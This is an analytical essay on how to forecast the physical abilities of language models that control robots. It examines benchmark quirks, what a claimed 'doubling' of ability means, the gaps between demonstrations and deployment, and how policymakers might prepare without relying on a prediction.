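Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precision tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack. Another model might have come first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks. The benchmark's makers now rank models built for robots separately from models like Astra.

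Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows the same unevenness in November's models. Nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, then made ten scored attempts at it in new rooms, keeping only the notes and code it had written. All nine walked the robot to its goal every time, and most of them usually played a melody on a toy piano. Together, the models put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts and no laundry in the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still scored 71 out of 100 because the ten tasks counted equally and included chess and an abacus.

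The software between the model and the robot also affects the results. Anthropic found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the model. In another of Robocurve's tests, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the same model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with modified ones, while the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Anyone who compared only the success rates could have mistaken this for a large improvement in the model.

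### The claim of doubling every two months

The Economist article, in Infobae's translation, says that by one measure the physical ability of language models connected to robots doubles every two months. The article doesn't name the measure or the tasks it is based on, so a forecaster can't use the figure as it stands.

Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, makes a similar claim and has published its workings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a doubling every five months over two years, and every five weeks since September 2026. Neither figure matches The Economist's two months, and there is no evidence that The Economist used this index. But Playground's method illustrates what "doubling" can mean.

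Playground rates models by how often they outscore one another on the same benchmark. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's,

odds of outscoring it = 10^(d / 400).

The baseline is π0, a Physical Intelligence model from 2024 with a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051, about 800 points higher, which gives odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor. Doubling the odds from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1 raises the chance of outscoring π0 only from 98% to 99%. A model could reach odds of 100 to 1 by completing 3% of tasks when π0 completed 2%, if it did so consistently enough.

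The five-week figure also depends heavily on two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in eight days, which multiplied the odds by five and accounts for more than two of the roughly three doublings in the last three months. According to Playground, specialised robot models are still on the slower trend.

Playground's simpler figures are more useful to a forecaster. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model could do at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. On the hardest tasks with real robots, however, the best language model finished only 10%, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use. Playground projects that this share will reach about 90% within a year if the recent pace holds, but only about 25% at the two-year pace, so the forecast depends heavily on which trend is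 used.

Language models' progress in other fields doesn't show which line to use. Playground found that, among 21 models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra was far better at robotics than its coding scores predicted, while Google's newest Gemini model improved greatly at coding and only a little at controlling robots. Playground believes that some laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots. Anthropic, by contrast, credited improvements in an earlier robot experiment to "much more general scaling". If Playground is right, the recent jump came partly from laboratories' decision to work on robotics, and a forecaster needs to know whether they will continue.

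### Successes and gaps

Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, on the optimists' error. Kelkar said that "we're doing a big extrapolation from watching videos of robots doing laundry" to a butler that can do everything.

Pessimists can make the same mistake with tasks that robots haven't done. Goldberg told Nautilus that humanoids still couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Google DeepMind had already shown a pair of robot arms tying a shoelace in 2024, and within weeks of Astra's release someone had posted a video of it slicing a cucumber. Goldberg's examples were poor evidence that useful robots were far off. His statement may still have been true, since these were demonstrations and neither robot was a humanoid. Holson chose his household challenges by looking for gaps in what robots had done, and told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated"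 what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) examines how reliable, fast, cheap and adaptable robots are at each task. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Figure's parcel robots were fast and kept going for a day, but they did only one job. Astra can attempt many jobs it has never seen, but it is slow and expensive. People can easily imagine a robot that combines the strengths of both, but nobody has built one.

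A gap in what robots can do is better evidence for a forecast when the forecaster explains why it persists. Goldberg's argument about the shortage of data is stronger than his vegetable example because people can track the hours of recorded data and check whether robots improve as they increase.

### Preparing without a prediction

Narayanan would rather not rely on forecasts of breakthroughs. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that even breakthrough technologies take a long time to spread, so societies can adapt to the ones they know are coming. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo's project began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he thinks policymakers should have used that time to work out how to compensate the drivers who would lose work.

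There are also good reasons to expect robots to spread slowly. Kelkar estimates that of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots, only about $20 goes on the machine and the rest goes on safety systems. The Hindustan Times article points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. Infobae's translation adds that local authorities and taxi drivers have held back driverless cars, and that robots threaten many more trades.

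Under Narayanan's approach, a ministry could start helping parcel sorters now without guessing when robots will be able to fold laundry. But it would still have to judge which visible technologies will succeed, and Waymo is an example chosen with hindsight. Moravec could see home robots on sale in the 1980s, but their makers failed. A long delay isn't guaranteed either. Astra controlled arms that people already owned, and once a million robots are in homes, their maker could send them all a new skill overnight.

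Some decisions also commit people for longer than the period of warning he describes. The Economist article expresses doubt that office workers who retrain as builders, electricians or plumbers will be safe from robots. It also argues that if robots take over production, companies will choose factory sites less for cheap labour and more for cheap land and energy. A government deciding whether to build power lines that will last 40 years has to rely on some forecast of this, even if it decides not to build them.

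Such decisions may need only a rough forecast. Suppose a student pays $20,000 for a four-year plumbing course starting in 2027, and the course raises her pay by $5,000 a year once she finishes. She recovers the fees by 2035. Whether robots take over plumbing in 2045 or 2065 doesn't affect that calculation, though it matters a great deal to the rest of her career. She needs to know how likely robots are to cut plumbers' pay before 2035, and slow deployment is a reason to think this unlikely. The government can't use the same reasoning for its power lines, because 40 years is long enough for either side's forecast to come true.
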